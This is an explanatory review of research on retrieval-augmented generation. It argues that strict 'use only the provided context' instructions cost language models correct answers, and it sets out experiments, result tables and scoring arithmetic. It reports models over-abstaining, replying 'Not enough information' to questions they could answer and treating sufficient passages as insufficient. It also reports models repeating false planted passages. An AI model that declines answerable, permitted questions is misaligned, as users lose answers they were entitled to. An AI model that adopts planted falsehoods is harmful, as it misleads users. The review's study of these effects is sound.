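# Why prompt instructions can suppress what a language model knows and lower its accuracy

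## How a retrieval prompt works and when obeying it costs correct answers

A large language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from documents that a system adds to the prompt. Systems that supply documents often instruct the model to use nothing else, which can stop it from giving correct answers it would otherwise have given. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gives one example. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was asked "What team did Kaepernick play for?" with no documents and answered "San Francisco 49ers". When the same question came with three passages from a search that had missed the answer, and an instruction to use only those passages, the model replied "Not enough information".

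Both runs used the same weights, but the second run's prompt added passages, a restriction on their use, and a set phrase for declining to answer.

### The parts of the prompt

A language model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its parameters, or weights, with no document in the prompt. This knowledge stops at the date of the training data, and models sometimes state false things as confidently as true ones. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for documents and puts their text, called the context, in the prompt before the model answers.

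Fasolino's system holds 19,597 sentences from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, and ten passages that Fasolino wrote for the test. A separate model, much smaller than the one that writes the answers, converts each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, ranks all the passages by how closely their lists match the question's, and takes the top three, even if none of them is useful. The prompt consists of an instruction, the numbered passages, the question and the word "Answer:", after which the larger model writes its answer.

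The instruction grounds the answer by telling the model to "Answer the question based ONLY on the provided context." It also tells the model to reply "Not enough information" when the context falls short. Declining in this way is called abstention, and it becomes over-abstention when the model would have answered correctly under another prompt.

A strict prompt limits the answer to the context, and a permissive prompt lets the model combine the context with its own knowledge. The terms come from *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), where the context consists of facts from a database and the permissive prompt tells the model to use them "along with your own knowledge". Companies that make the models publish both kinds for developers to copy. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 includes a strict prompt that requires the model to decline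 "even if a user insists on you answering", and a permissive one that allows outside knowledge when the question needs it and the model is confident. Google's *Prompt design strategies* has a stricter clause for Gemini 3 Flash that rules out common sense and inference as well as the model's own knowledge.

Permissive prompts also differ. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds. Under a Context-First instruction, the model falls back on memory when the documents don't help, while under a Memory-First instruction, it turns to the documents only when unsure. They call the strict kind of prompt Context-Exclusive.

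People sometimes contrast such answers with what a model knows "unprompted", which in these studies can only mean "without an instruction that restricts the use of memory", since every test needs some prompt, even if it is only the question. The closest test is closed-book answering, with no documents and no such restriction, but its prompts vary between studies. Fasolino's closed-book prompt included an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge. Canedo's nearest equivalent keeps the permissive prompt and replaces the facts with "No facts are available".

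### Four cases

Whether obeying the prompt loses correct answers depends on whether the model knows the answer and whether the context contains it. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Divide-Then-Align*. They asked a model the same question several times without documents and counted the answer as known if the share of correct replies passed a threshold. They counted a question as covered if the retrieved passages contained or directly implied the answer, which GPT-4o judged when they built their training data. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division and gives the cases the names in the table. The strict column assumes perfect obedience. The counts come from Sun and colleagues for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, with three Wikipedia passages per question.

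| Case | Model knows | Context contains | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-Gold | yes | yes | correct answer | correct answer | 3,229 |
| Known-Noisy | yes | no | abstention | correct answer from memory | 1,721 |
| Unknown-Gold | no | yes | correct answer from context | correct answer from context | 3,387 |
| Unknown-Noisy | no | no | abstention | abstention or a wrong guess | 2,976 |

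A strict prompt loses correct answers only in the Known-Noisy row, where the model knows the answer but the context doesn't contain it. In the Unknown-Noisy row, it helps by replacing wrong guesses with abstentions. It should make no difference in the two Gold rows.

That "should" depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model reads a useful passage equally well under either prompt, but Wu and colleagues found that restricting models to the context lowered performance by up to 17% even when retrieval was ideal. The second is that a model following the prompt is allowed to draw the obvious conclusion from a passage. Google's clause forbids this, so a model that followed it exactly would decline to answer some questions that Sun and colleagues count as covered.

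The Known-Noisy row holds 15% of the TriviaQA questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the same model has 122 such questions out of 3,610, or about 3%. The share grows with what the model knows. On TriviaQA, it was 10% for Llama 2 7B and 18% for the larger Llama 2 13B. All of these models are old and small, and the share would probably be higher for a current model, unless better retrieval offset the increase.

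Both papers use the four cases to train models. They treat "I don't know" as a fault in the Known-Noisy case ("overly conservative", as Sun and colleagues put it). In the Unknown-Noisy case, they train models to abstain and train against even the true answer, on the view that a model without evidence could only have reached it by luck. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a benchmark for this last case from questions about features added to the game Minecraft after their document collection's cutoff date.

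### A worked example

If retrieval finds the answer to 70 of 100 questions and the model answers 95% of those correctly, a strict prompt, perfectly obeyed, gives 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% correct. If the same model answers 75% correctly closed-book, the strict prompt lowers accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, even though retrieval worked on most questions and the model made few mistakes with the retrieved text.

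Suppose further that the model can answer 60% of the 30 uncovered questions, or 18, correctly from memory. The other 57 of the 75 closed-book successes must then be among the covered questions. Retrieval raises those 57 to 66.5, a gain of 9.5, but the strict prompt loses the 18 by ruling out answers from memory. With these figures, retrieval would have to cover about 79 questions in 100 for the strict prompt to match the accuracy of no retrieval.

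A permissive prompt lets the model use both the retrieved text and its memory. If the model answers from memory whenever the text doesn't cover a question, it adds the 18 correct answers and reaches 84.5% accuracy, but it also adds 12 wrong answers.

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Strict | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30 |
| Permissive | 84.5 | 15.5 | 0 |

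Fasolino's measurements show the same pattern as the first two rows. The model answered correctly in 83.7% of closed-book runs and in 77.6% of runs with ordinary retrieval under the strict prompt. The test had only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to other material.

The permissive prompt will always have higher accuracy here, because accuracy scores both abstentions and wrong answers as zero. If a correct answer instead earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the strict prompt scores 66.5 − 3.5*k* and the permissive prompt scores 84.5 − 15.5*k*. They tie at *k* = 1.5, so the strict prompt is better if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The strict prompt also beats closed-book answering, which makes 25 errors, once *k* passes 0.4.

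The break-even penalty between the strict and permissive prompts doesn't depend on the 70% coverage. If memory is right on a fraction *m* of the uncovered questions, the permissive prompt gains *m* points and loses *k*(1 − *m*) on each one, on average, so the two prompts tie when *k* = *m*/(1 − *m*). The example's 60% is generous to the permissive prompt. In the counts for Llama 3 8B, memory was right on 37% of the uncovered TriviaQA questions and under 10% of the uncovered Natural Questions, which puts the break-even penalties near 0.6 and 0.1. For that model, on those questions, the strict prompt scores higher even if wrong answers carry only a small penalty.

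A penalty can also be written as a confidence threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A penalty of 1.5 corresponds to *t* = 0.6, which equals memory's success rate on the uncovered questions because answering them from memory earns zero on average at that penalty.

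A model could score higher than it does under either prompt by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. Suppose that its memory is right 90% of the time on half of the 30 uncovered questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which still averages 60%. With a penalty of 3, answering all of them scores 18 − 36 = −18 points, answering none scores 0, and answering only the better half scores 13.5 − 4.5 = 9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this rule to work by Chow in 1970. The rule helps only if the model can tell the two halves apart and acts on the difference, and Moon's tests found little sign that small open models apply a threshold stated in the prompt.

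### Why designers restrict the model anyway

For many systems, the Known-Noisy row is nearly empty. OpenAI's guide includes a sample prompt for a customer-service agent at a fictional phone company, NewTelco. The agent may use only retrieved text to answer questions about the company, its products or a customer's account. No model has learned a customer's last bill from its training data, and anything it might recall about phone tariffs could be years out of date. On such questions, the restriction loses almost no correct answers and prevents many invented ones.

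The NewTelco prompt also requires a citation after each statement taken from a policy document. A customer or lawyer can use the citation to check the statement, but an answer from the model's memory comes with no document to check, even when it is right.

The broader motive is to reduce hallucination, meaning plausible falsehoods in a model's output. Anthropic's developer guide *Reduce hallucinations* suggests telling the model to use only the provided documents and not its general knowledge. Some researchers would go further and prevent the model from memorizing facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models whose pretraining suppresses factual recall. They gave fewer unsupported answers than ordinary models when they had a search tool, and abstained more often when the evidence was insufficient.

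The restriction also lowers accuracy when the context contains a wrong answer, because a model that may not use its memory has nothing to check the false document against. The four cases cover only whether the context contains the right answer, so they leave this out. Fasolino altered passages after retrieval, for instance by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. With all three passages altered, the model failed on 72% of the questions it had answered correctly from the unaltered text, sometimes by abstaining and sometimes by giving a wrong answer.

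### Three scores that come apart

The Madrid passage also shows why studies of strict prompts can seem to disagree when they measure different things. If the model answers "Madrid" under a strict prompt, the answer is wrong, but it follows the instruction and has perfect context faithfulness, meaning agreement with the supplied context whether or not the context is true. "Paris" would be accurate, but it would contradict the context and break the instruction. If we remove every passage about the tower, "Not enough information" follows the instruction but scores zero for accuracy, while "Paris" is accurate but still breaks the instruction. Under a permissive prompt, "Paris" would break no instruction, though the context still would not support it.

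Wu and colleagues therefore let the correct reply vary with the instruction, and state that their scores measure faithfulness to what the user asked for, which may differ from the truth. They give the example of medical fact-checking, where one user wants answers only from peer-reviewed studies and another wants the model's own knowledge. The reply about Kaepernick was correct by their standard but a failure by that of Shin and colleagues, who think a model ought to fall back on what it knows. The two standards conflict only over what the user wanted, which no experiment on the model can settle. Shin and colleagues do at least score answering and abstaining separately before combining them, so a model cannot do well by always declining or never declining.

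### What might cause the loss

The arithmetic above assumes the model obeys the prompt perfectly. In practice, a drop in accuracy under a strict prompt could have several causes, and more than one may apply at once.

- The model obeys and withholds. The answer is still available, and a permissive prompt over the same passages should bring it back. Fasolino's model abstained in all 147 runs with three off-topic passages, as this explanation predicts.
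- A cue triggers abstention whatever the model knows. The phrase "Not enough information" may invite its own use, in which case abstention should rise even on easy questions with no documents in the prompt. In Moon's tests, one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.
- The documents displace memory. Irrelevant or misleading text pulls the model away from an answer it would otherwise give, so the loss should persist under a permissive prompt. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) counts questions that models answered correctly with no context and wrongly after retrieval, and suggests that training to follow instructions biases some models towards whatever text the user provides.
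- Extra instructions interfere with the task. A strict prompt often comes with other demands, such as a fixed format or a list of evidence, and these might lower accuracy by themselves. Instructions that have nothing to do with documents should then do similar damage.
- The scoring misreads the answers. Canedo's strict prompt required a short answer followed by lines of evidence, while the permissive prompt left the form open. With correct facts in the context, a change in how the scoring program handled irregular replies reversed which prompt came out ahead, and Canedo reports that comparison as unmeasurable.

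## Experiments that change the instruction to use only the supplied facts

The most direct way to separate these causes is to change the instruction while keeping the model, questions and documents the same. Separating the effect of the instruction from that of the documents takes at least four arms, or combinations of prompt and context, because each instruction must be run with and without documents. Few studies have run all four, and one study reached a false finding because its arms were mismatched.

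### Restricting a model to facts it does not have

Canedo tested six models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They answered 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Each question came with about 50 facts, usually including the ones needed to answer it. These facts came from the database query that defines the correct answer, so the study has no search step.

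The strict prompt required the model to answer "using only the provided facts" in a line beginning "Answer:", followed by a list of the facts it used. The permissive prompt did not specify a format.

The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the reply and the right answer. F1 equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the reply's words that appear in the right answer and *R* is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the reply. A perfect reply scores 1. If the right answer is "Seoul" and the model replies "Seoul South Korea", *P* is 1/3, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.5.

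| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Without the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |
| Another question's facts | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| The question's own facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |

In the first row, the sentence "No facts are available" replaced the facts, and the models scored more than eight times as high without the restriction as with it. With a reworded strict prompt ("Base your answer exclusively on the facts provided below"), they scored even lower, at 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one choice of words. The strict prompt also didn't include a ready-made phrase for declining, so the effect doesn't depend on that either.

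According to later passages in the paper, the 0.299 came from a third prompt, a plain instruction to "answer to the best of your knowledge", although the introduction attributes it to the permissive prompt. Canedo never ran the permissive prompt without facts. The first row therefore compares two prompts that differ in format and general wording as well as in the restriction, so the exact ratio means little. The restriction probably still accounts for most of the gap, since the permissive prompt reached 0.231 even when all the facts were useless.

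The second row is closer to what happens when a search fails. Each question came with facts chosen for a different question, and the strict prompt brought the score almost to zero. Under the permissive prompt, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without facts and 0.006 on those they could not. The regained accuracy therefore came from the models' memory, which the strict prompt had kept out of the answers.

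The unrelated facts may also have led the models to use less of what they remembered. The score of 0.231 is 0.068 below the score with no facts, but the change of prompt could explain some or all of that difference. The direction of the change also differed between models. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 with no facts to 0.387 with unrelated ones, and GPT-5 Mini rose from 0.282 to 0.356, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 even with the restriction removed.

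### How mismatched prompts made documents look harmful

Canedo first set out to measure how much the facts helped. When the model received facts, the strict prompt told it to use only those facts, to make sure it read them. Without facts, that instruction seemed pointless, so Canedo used the "best of your knowledge" prompt. The facts raised the score on questions that needed one or two reasoning steps, but appeared to lower it by 0.082 on three-step questions and 0.338 on four-step questions. Canedo initially interpreted this to mean that facts written out as text interfere with reasoning over several steps.

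The comparison had changed two things at once, because the models given facts could not use their memory, while those without facts could. When Canedo also ran the strict prompt without facts, the harm disappeared. The table shows all three arms, with the last column calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Reasoning steps | Questions | Strict, no facts | Strict, correct facts | Unrestricted, no facts |
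|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.014 | 0.823 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.046 | 0.567 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.044 | 0.311 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.061 | 0.208 | 0.55 |

The retracted finding compared the last two columns. When both arms use the strict prompt, supplying the facts raises the score by 0.809, 0.521, 0.268 and 0.147. The last gain could easily be due to chance, because it comes from 12 questions, seven of which showed no benefit.

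In the table, the strict prompt also seems to lower accuracy more as reasoning gets longer, but the number of steps may explain little of this effect. All the one-step and two-step questions come from one public collection, and all the longer ones come from another. Only 16 of the 43 sets of facts in the second collection contained the complete answer, compared with 76 of 82 in the first. For example, one four-step question asks where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, but its "correct" facts are about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. Many of the longer questions may therefore be Known-Noisy cases, where a strict prompt is expected to lose correct answers.

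Canedo concludes from the retraction that if the prompt with documents includes an instruction to use only the documents, the prompt without them must include it too. Canedo suspects that other studies break this rule but has not surveyed them. Fasolino used a different prompt for closed-book answering because "answer only from the context" has no meaning without a context. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, left out the arm without documents for a similar reason. A model can still be run on such a prompt, and the 0.035 came from doing so.

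A comparison with matched prompts is narrower than it may seem. A model told not to use its memory scores almost nothing without documents, so any useful document will look valuable. The gain on one-step questions is about 0.81 against that baseline, but about 0.65 against a baseline that may use its memory. The choice of baseline may also help explain a disagreement with *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), which let its baseline models use memory. In that paper, facts from a public medical database changed scores on medical exam questions by at most 3.4 points in either direction. Facts about invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have learned, raised accuracy from roughly chance to nearly 100%. Canedo attributes the contrast to the baselines, but the table suggests this is only part of the explanation. The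 models scored just 0.17 on the one-step questions when they could use their memory, so most of those facts were new to them or hard to recall.

Someone deciding whether to install a retrieval system has good reason to compare the strict prompt with documents against an unrestricted model without them, because those are the two systems they are choosing between. But it is a mistake to attribute the whole difference to the documents, because the instructions differ too.

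The retraction doesn't show that documents are harmless, either. With the permissive prompt and correct facts, the models scored 0.425 on the four-step questions, below the 0.545 they reached from memory. This comparison again uses two different prompts and only 12 questions, four of which had the complete answer in their facts. Settling whether the documents lowered accuracy would require the missing test, the permissive prompt without facts.

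### Why the cost with correct facts remains unknown

For a system whose search usually works, the important comparison is in the last row of the first table, where both prompts came with the question's own facts. The permissive prompt seems to score about 0.05 higher there, but a change in the scoring program can reverse that result.

The scoring program first looks for a line beginning "Answer:". If there isn't one, a fallback tries to find the answer in the free text. The strict prompt requires such a line, and the fallback was never needed for replies to it. Under the permissive prompt, models usually wrote ordinary prose, and the fallback recovered answers from 76 replies. This raised the permissive score from about 0.54 to 0.63, while the strict score stayed near 0.58. The strict prompt therefore scores 0.045 lower than the permissive prompt with the fallback on, but 0.039 higher with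 it off. Both differences are statistically significant, so more trials of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

The fallback has little effect on the other comparisons. It recovered no replies in either arm without facts, and turning it off lowers the permissive score by only about 0.005 when the supplied facts come from another question.

Canedo also grouped the questions by how well each model answered them without facts. If the strict prompt lowers scores by keeping the model from using its memory, the drop should be largest on the questions it answered best. With the fallback on, the strict prompt lowered scores by 0.127 on questions the model could answer without facts and by 0.042 on those it could partly answer, but raised them by 0.012 on those it could not answer. With the fallback off, scores fell by 0.024 on the first group and rose by 0.034 on the second and 0.090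 on the third. The order of the groups is the same, but the drop on the first group is no longer distinguishable from zero, and the strict prompt now appears to help on questions the model could not answer.

Even the ordering of losses by knowledge level may reflect answers missing from the supplied facts. With the fallback on, the first collection shows no accuracy loss at any level of knowledge. In the second, whose facts often lacked the answer, the loss rises to 0.306 on the questions the models knew best. If the missing answers caused that loss, it would be weak evidence of how well models read a correct passage under a strict prompt.

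A better scoring program would not be enough, because the strict prompt both restricts the model and makes it list evidence. Canedo proposes a two-by-two experiment to separate them, with every prompt asking for the same "Answer:" line:

| | May use memory | Must use only the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer line only | A | B |
| Answer line and list of evidence | C | D |

The score in A minus the score in B is the drop caused by the restriction without the list, and C minus D is the drop with the list. A minus C and B minus D measure the drop caused by asking for evidence. If the restriction lowers the score by different amounts in the two rows, the two demands interact. This could happen if having to cite a supplied fact already makes a model less likely to answer from memory. Researchers would also need to test the scoring program on separate replies to confirm that it reads both formats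 equally well.

Nobody has run this experiment on these questions, though it would be feasible. Testing four prompts, each with correct facts, unrelated facts and no facts, would take 9,000 trials with the same questions and models, compared with 30,841 in the original study.

The answer format probably matters. Asking for the evidence before the answer lowered F1 by 0.021 in Canedo's experiments, although the models cited the supplied facts more accurately. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) tested ten instructions to follow a passage and found that adding "Answer with one word only" raised scores by 4 to 12 points, depending on the model. A model allowed a longer answer can give the passage's answer and then add that it is actually incorrect. *TrustMargin* (2026) avoids this problem by asking for short answers in the same style with and without retrieved passages.

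### A small model with off-topic passages

Fasolino's three control arms used ordinary passages and a real search step, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 147 runs in each. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Arm | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 123 (83.7%) | 24 | 0 |
| Retrieved passages, strict prompt | 114 (77.6%) | 15 | 18 |
| True but off-topic passages, strict prompt | 0 | 0 | 147 (100%) |

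The model answered eight questions correctly closed-book but not with retrieved passages, and Fasolino traces these losses to searches that missed the answer. Retrieval lowered accuracy here, but the strict arm also gave nine fewer wrong answers, so it scores better when a wrong answer loses more points than a correct one gains.

In the off-topic arm, the model never used knowledge that it had shown in the closed-book arm. Fasolino concludes that the model obeys the instruction "absolutely" and that context replaces memory instead of competing with it. The data fit the claim about obedience, but they don't establish that context replaces memory, because no arm combined the off-topic passages with permission to use memory. Canedo's experiment with another question's facts partly supplies that comparison, and most of the models in it did recover answers when the restriction was removed. The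 strict prompt's ready-made phrase for abstaining may also have contributed to Fasolino's result.

The results come from 37 distinct questions and one small model, compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Fasolino acknowledges that the closed-book and strict arms also had different system prompts, so other differences between those prompts may contribute to the six-point gap. An automatic keyword test scored the answers, and nobody checked its scores against human judgment. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding that the model abstained all 147 times.

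### Multiple-choice answers that need no parser

A test that only lets the model return a letter avoids the parsing problem. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models (8 to 32 billion parameters) on 959 questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option, "Insufficient information". One prompt gave no instruction about the context. The other told the model to use only evidence that applied to the exact question, and to choose the fifth option if that evidence was missing or conflicting.

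In one condition, the context stated the correct answer, and in another it stated something true about the wrong time, place or entity. For example, a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, might come with the figure for 2016. For the second condition, Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly without context.

| Context | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | "Insufficient information" |
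|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | None | 98.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| States the answer | Context only | 91.3% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| True, but about something else | None | 56.8% | 31.0% | 12.2% |
| True, but about something else | Context only | 7.0% | 15.2% | 77.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest measurement of the Known-Noisy loss on identical material. The instruction cut correct answers by 50 percentage points and wrong answers by 16, so it improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about three times the credit for a correct one. The choice of questions exaggerates the loss, because it excludes every question the model had failed to answer correctly from memory. Some of the "known" answers were also lucky guesses. In a subset of 200 questions, only 62% of the answers that were right with no context stayed right when the options were reordered.

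Following the prompt meant abstaining in this case, and five of the six models did so on 78% to 94% of these questions. The sixth, OLMo 2 13B, abstained on 29% and gave the misleading answer on 63%.

The first two rows are more surprising because the correct answer was in the prompt. A model that followed the instruction should have lost no accuracy, yet accuracy fell by more than seven points. This result bears directly on the quantity Canedo could not measure, and it agrees with what Wu and colleagues found for ideal retrieval. Nearly all the lost correct answers became wrong answers instead of abstentions. Much of the fall came from Qwen3 8B, which dropped to 77.9%, and Qwen3 14B, which dropped to 81.3%. The other four models scored between 93% and 99%.

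The models' failing to use what they already knew explains little of this loss. According to Wang and colleagues' counts, Qwen3 8B answered 387 questions correctly with no context, and it still answered 368 of them (95%) correctly under the instruction. On the other 572 questions, it chose the correct answer only 379 times (66%), even though the context stated it. For Qwen3 14B, the corresponding shares are 96% and 68%. The instruction seems to have made these models worse at using new information from the context. A long prompt with several conditions might interfere with reading in this way, but we can't tell from this experiment which condition was responsible.

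### Policy questions with the answer removed

Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions its knowledge base couldn't answer, where designers usually want a model to decline to answer. They asked it 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore, after removing the entry that contained the answer. A basic prompt told the model to cite a fact, or to say "no citation" if none was relevant. A conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the context, to avoid external knowledge and to say "I don't know" when the context had no clear answer. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was at least partly correct. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

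| Arm | At least partly correct | Mostly wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no context | 78 | 247 | 6 |
| Basic prompt, five related entries | 59 | 139 | 133 |
| Conservative prompt, five related entries | 43 | 87 | 201 |

The first two arms share a prompt, so the difference between them comes from the entries, which were on related subjects but lacked the answer. With the entries, GPT-4o gave 19 fewer acceptable answers and 108 fewer bad ones. The conservative prompt reduced these by a further 16 and 52. On this material, it scores higher than the basic prompt if the penalty for a bad answer is more than about a third of the credit for an acceptable one. GPT-4o's recall of Singapore's rules was poor, so the restriction had few good answers to suppress.

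The experiment did not test the conservative prompt with no context, which would have shown whether the related entries still matter when the model is not allowed to use its memory.

### False documents and an instruction to ignore them

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the same change of instruction with documents that contradicted what the models knew. It gave five models 100 questions, mostly about films and books, each with a sentence that stated a false answer. One prompt told the model to answer "Based ONLY on" the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead.

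Under the first prompt, all five models gave the false answer almost every time. Under the second, GPT-5.5 gave it in 6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%, Llama 4 Maverick in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. The first three could nearly always still give their original answer with the false sentence in the prompt. The other two often repeated the false sentence despite the instruction, especially on obscure subjects. Llama did so for 56% of the least known subjects and 27% of the best known.

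These figures measure context faithfulness, not accuracy. The second prompt is also stronger than the permissive prompts in the other experiments, because it tells the model to disregard the document.

Most of the difference between the two prompts comes from the false sentence. In a larger test with 450 questions, Jeripity Venkata placed the false sentence before the question with no instruction, and the models followed it in 85% to 99% of cases. Wang and colleagues tested false statements about the right subject, and their models chose the false answer on 75% of questions with no instruction and on 69% with the context-only instruction. Models tend to follow a document that answers the question whether or not they are told to. The instruction makes much more difference when the document doesn't answer the question, because a model without the instruction often falls back on memory in that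 case.

### What changing the instruction can and cannot show

If a model misses an answer under the strict prompt but gives it under a permissive prompt that removes the restriction, that is good evidence that the strict prompt suppressed the answer. If the model misses it under both prompts, the result is ambiguous, because the model may never have learned the answer or the documents may have kept the model from giving it. A closed-book test, which supplies no documents, helps to separate these explanations, provided that its prompt otherwise matches the permissive one.

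None of these experiments changes only the restriction. Canedo's strict prompt also asks for evidence, the prompts from Fasolino and from Foo and colleagues include a phrase for abstaining, and Wang and colleagues' prompt sets conditions on which evidence counts, so each result reflects the whole prompt. The large losses with unhelpful documents appear under several different strict prompts, which makes the restriction the most likely common cause. The smaller loss with correct documents has not been shown across several strict prompts, so a different clause could be causing it.

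The outputs also can't show whether a model that abstains recalled the answer without stating it, or whether the instruction prevented the recall. In either case, the model would give the same reply and could still give the answer under a permissive prompt.

The size of the loss in these experiments depends on the contexts the researchers chose. An arm with only off-topic documents shows what a strict prompt does when retrieval fails, but not how often it fails. To estimate the loss in a working system, its designers would need to know how many of their users' questions are Known-Noisy cases.

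## Experiments that invite the model to abstain

Most of the strict prompts above ban answers from memory and invite the model to decline. Other researchers have kept the ban and changed only the invitation, or have added an invitation to questions that involve no retrieval. Some then made the model answer the questions it had declined, to test whether it could answer them correctly.

### One added sentence

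Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small open models: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each answered 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two passages. Every question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

- Supportive: all five passages come from the articles that answer the question, with repeats where there are too few.
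- Degraded: two of the five are related passages that lack the answer.
- Missing: all five lack the answer.
- Misleading: one passage has its answer swapped for a wrong one, such as another singer's name, and the other four lack the answer. The swap worked cleanly for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

The baseline prompt tells the model to answer "using ONLY the provided context". The comparison prompt adds one sentence telling the model to abstain if the context lacks enough information. Setiawan describes the baseline as having no abstention cue, but its output format requires the model to write either "answer" or "abstain" in one field. The baseline was therefore already strict and already let the model abstain, so the experiment measures the effect of spelling out that option.

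The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the models and question sets. The "missing" row is calculated from the separate rates for the 532 questions.

| Context | Baseline | With the abstention rule | With a step-by-step check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 91.7% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Degraded | 91.4% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Missing | 6.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Misleading | 58.2% | 41.6% | 37.8% |

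The rule should change nothing in the first row, where the context contains the answer, but it turned 378 of the 3,000 responses from answers into abstentions. Of these, 173 (45.8%) had matched the reference answer exactly, including "Jordan Fisher" for a question about a Pro Bowl halftime show. Of the other 205, only 71 shared no words with the reference, and Setiawan calls the remaining 134 near-misses under a strict scoring method. The rule therefore removed between 173 and 307 correct answers. If all 205 were wrong, the rule raises the score on these questions when the penalty *k* for a wrong answer is above 0.84. If the near-misses were correct, *k* has to be above 4.3.

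Suppressed memory can explain only a few of these losses. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly, so they must have read most of the lost answers in the context. The added sentence made them treat sufficient text as insufficient. The calculation for a perfectly obedient model doesn't include this kind of over-abstention.

Phi-4-mini accounts for about three-quarters of the drop. Its answer rate with supportive context fell from 89.0% to 56.2% on Natural Questions and from 85.4% to 63.0% on HotpotQA. The other two models lost between 1 and 8 points, about 5 on average, which is probably a better guide to the sentence's effect on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Setiawan's own measure of false abstention shows no loss in this row because it covers only questions a model answered correctly with the rule in place.

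The rule also prevented errors, because models answered 16.6 percentage points less often when the context was misleading, and nearly all their answers in those cases were wrong. But they still answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A passage with a false answer in it still contains enough information to answer the question, so a rule about sufficiency gives the model no reason to reject it.

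To catch such passages, Setiawan compared each answer with the model's closed-book answer and abstained when a confident closed-book answer disagreed. This cut answers to misleading context to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers to supportive context. A variant that used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer discarded 31% of them. In a test with Llama on Natural Questions, replacing the closed-book answer with the true one reduced this loss from 30.5% to 1.1%. Most of the loss had therefore come from wrong closed-book answers, which limits how far a small model's own knowledge can be used to check passages.

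### When abstaining earns full marks

Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, scores abstention as the only correct response when the context is missing or misleading, so even a true answer counts as a failure.

With the abstention rule and no evidence, Llama abstained on all 202 Natural Questions items in the "missing" row, a perfect result by this standard. When allowed to use its memory, still without passages, the same model answered about 66 of them correctly. Both Sun and colleagues and Shin and colleagues would count the abstentions on those 66 questions as failures. Canedo's strict prompt, which scored 0.035 with no facts, would look close to ideal on GRAB-RAG.

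A benchmark can't detect the loss of known answers if it gives full marks whenever the model abstains when no evidence is provided, because a prompt that suppressed every known answer would get the top score.

### An "Unknown" option for true-or-false questions

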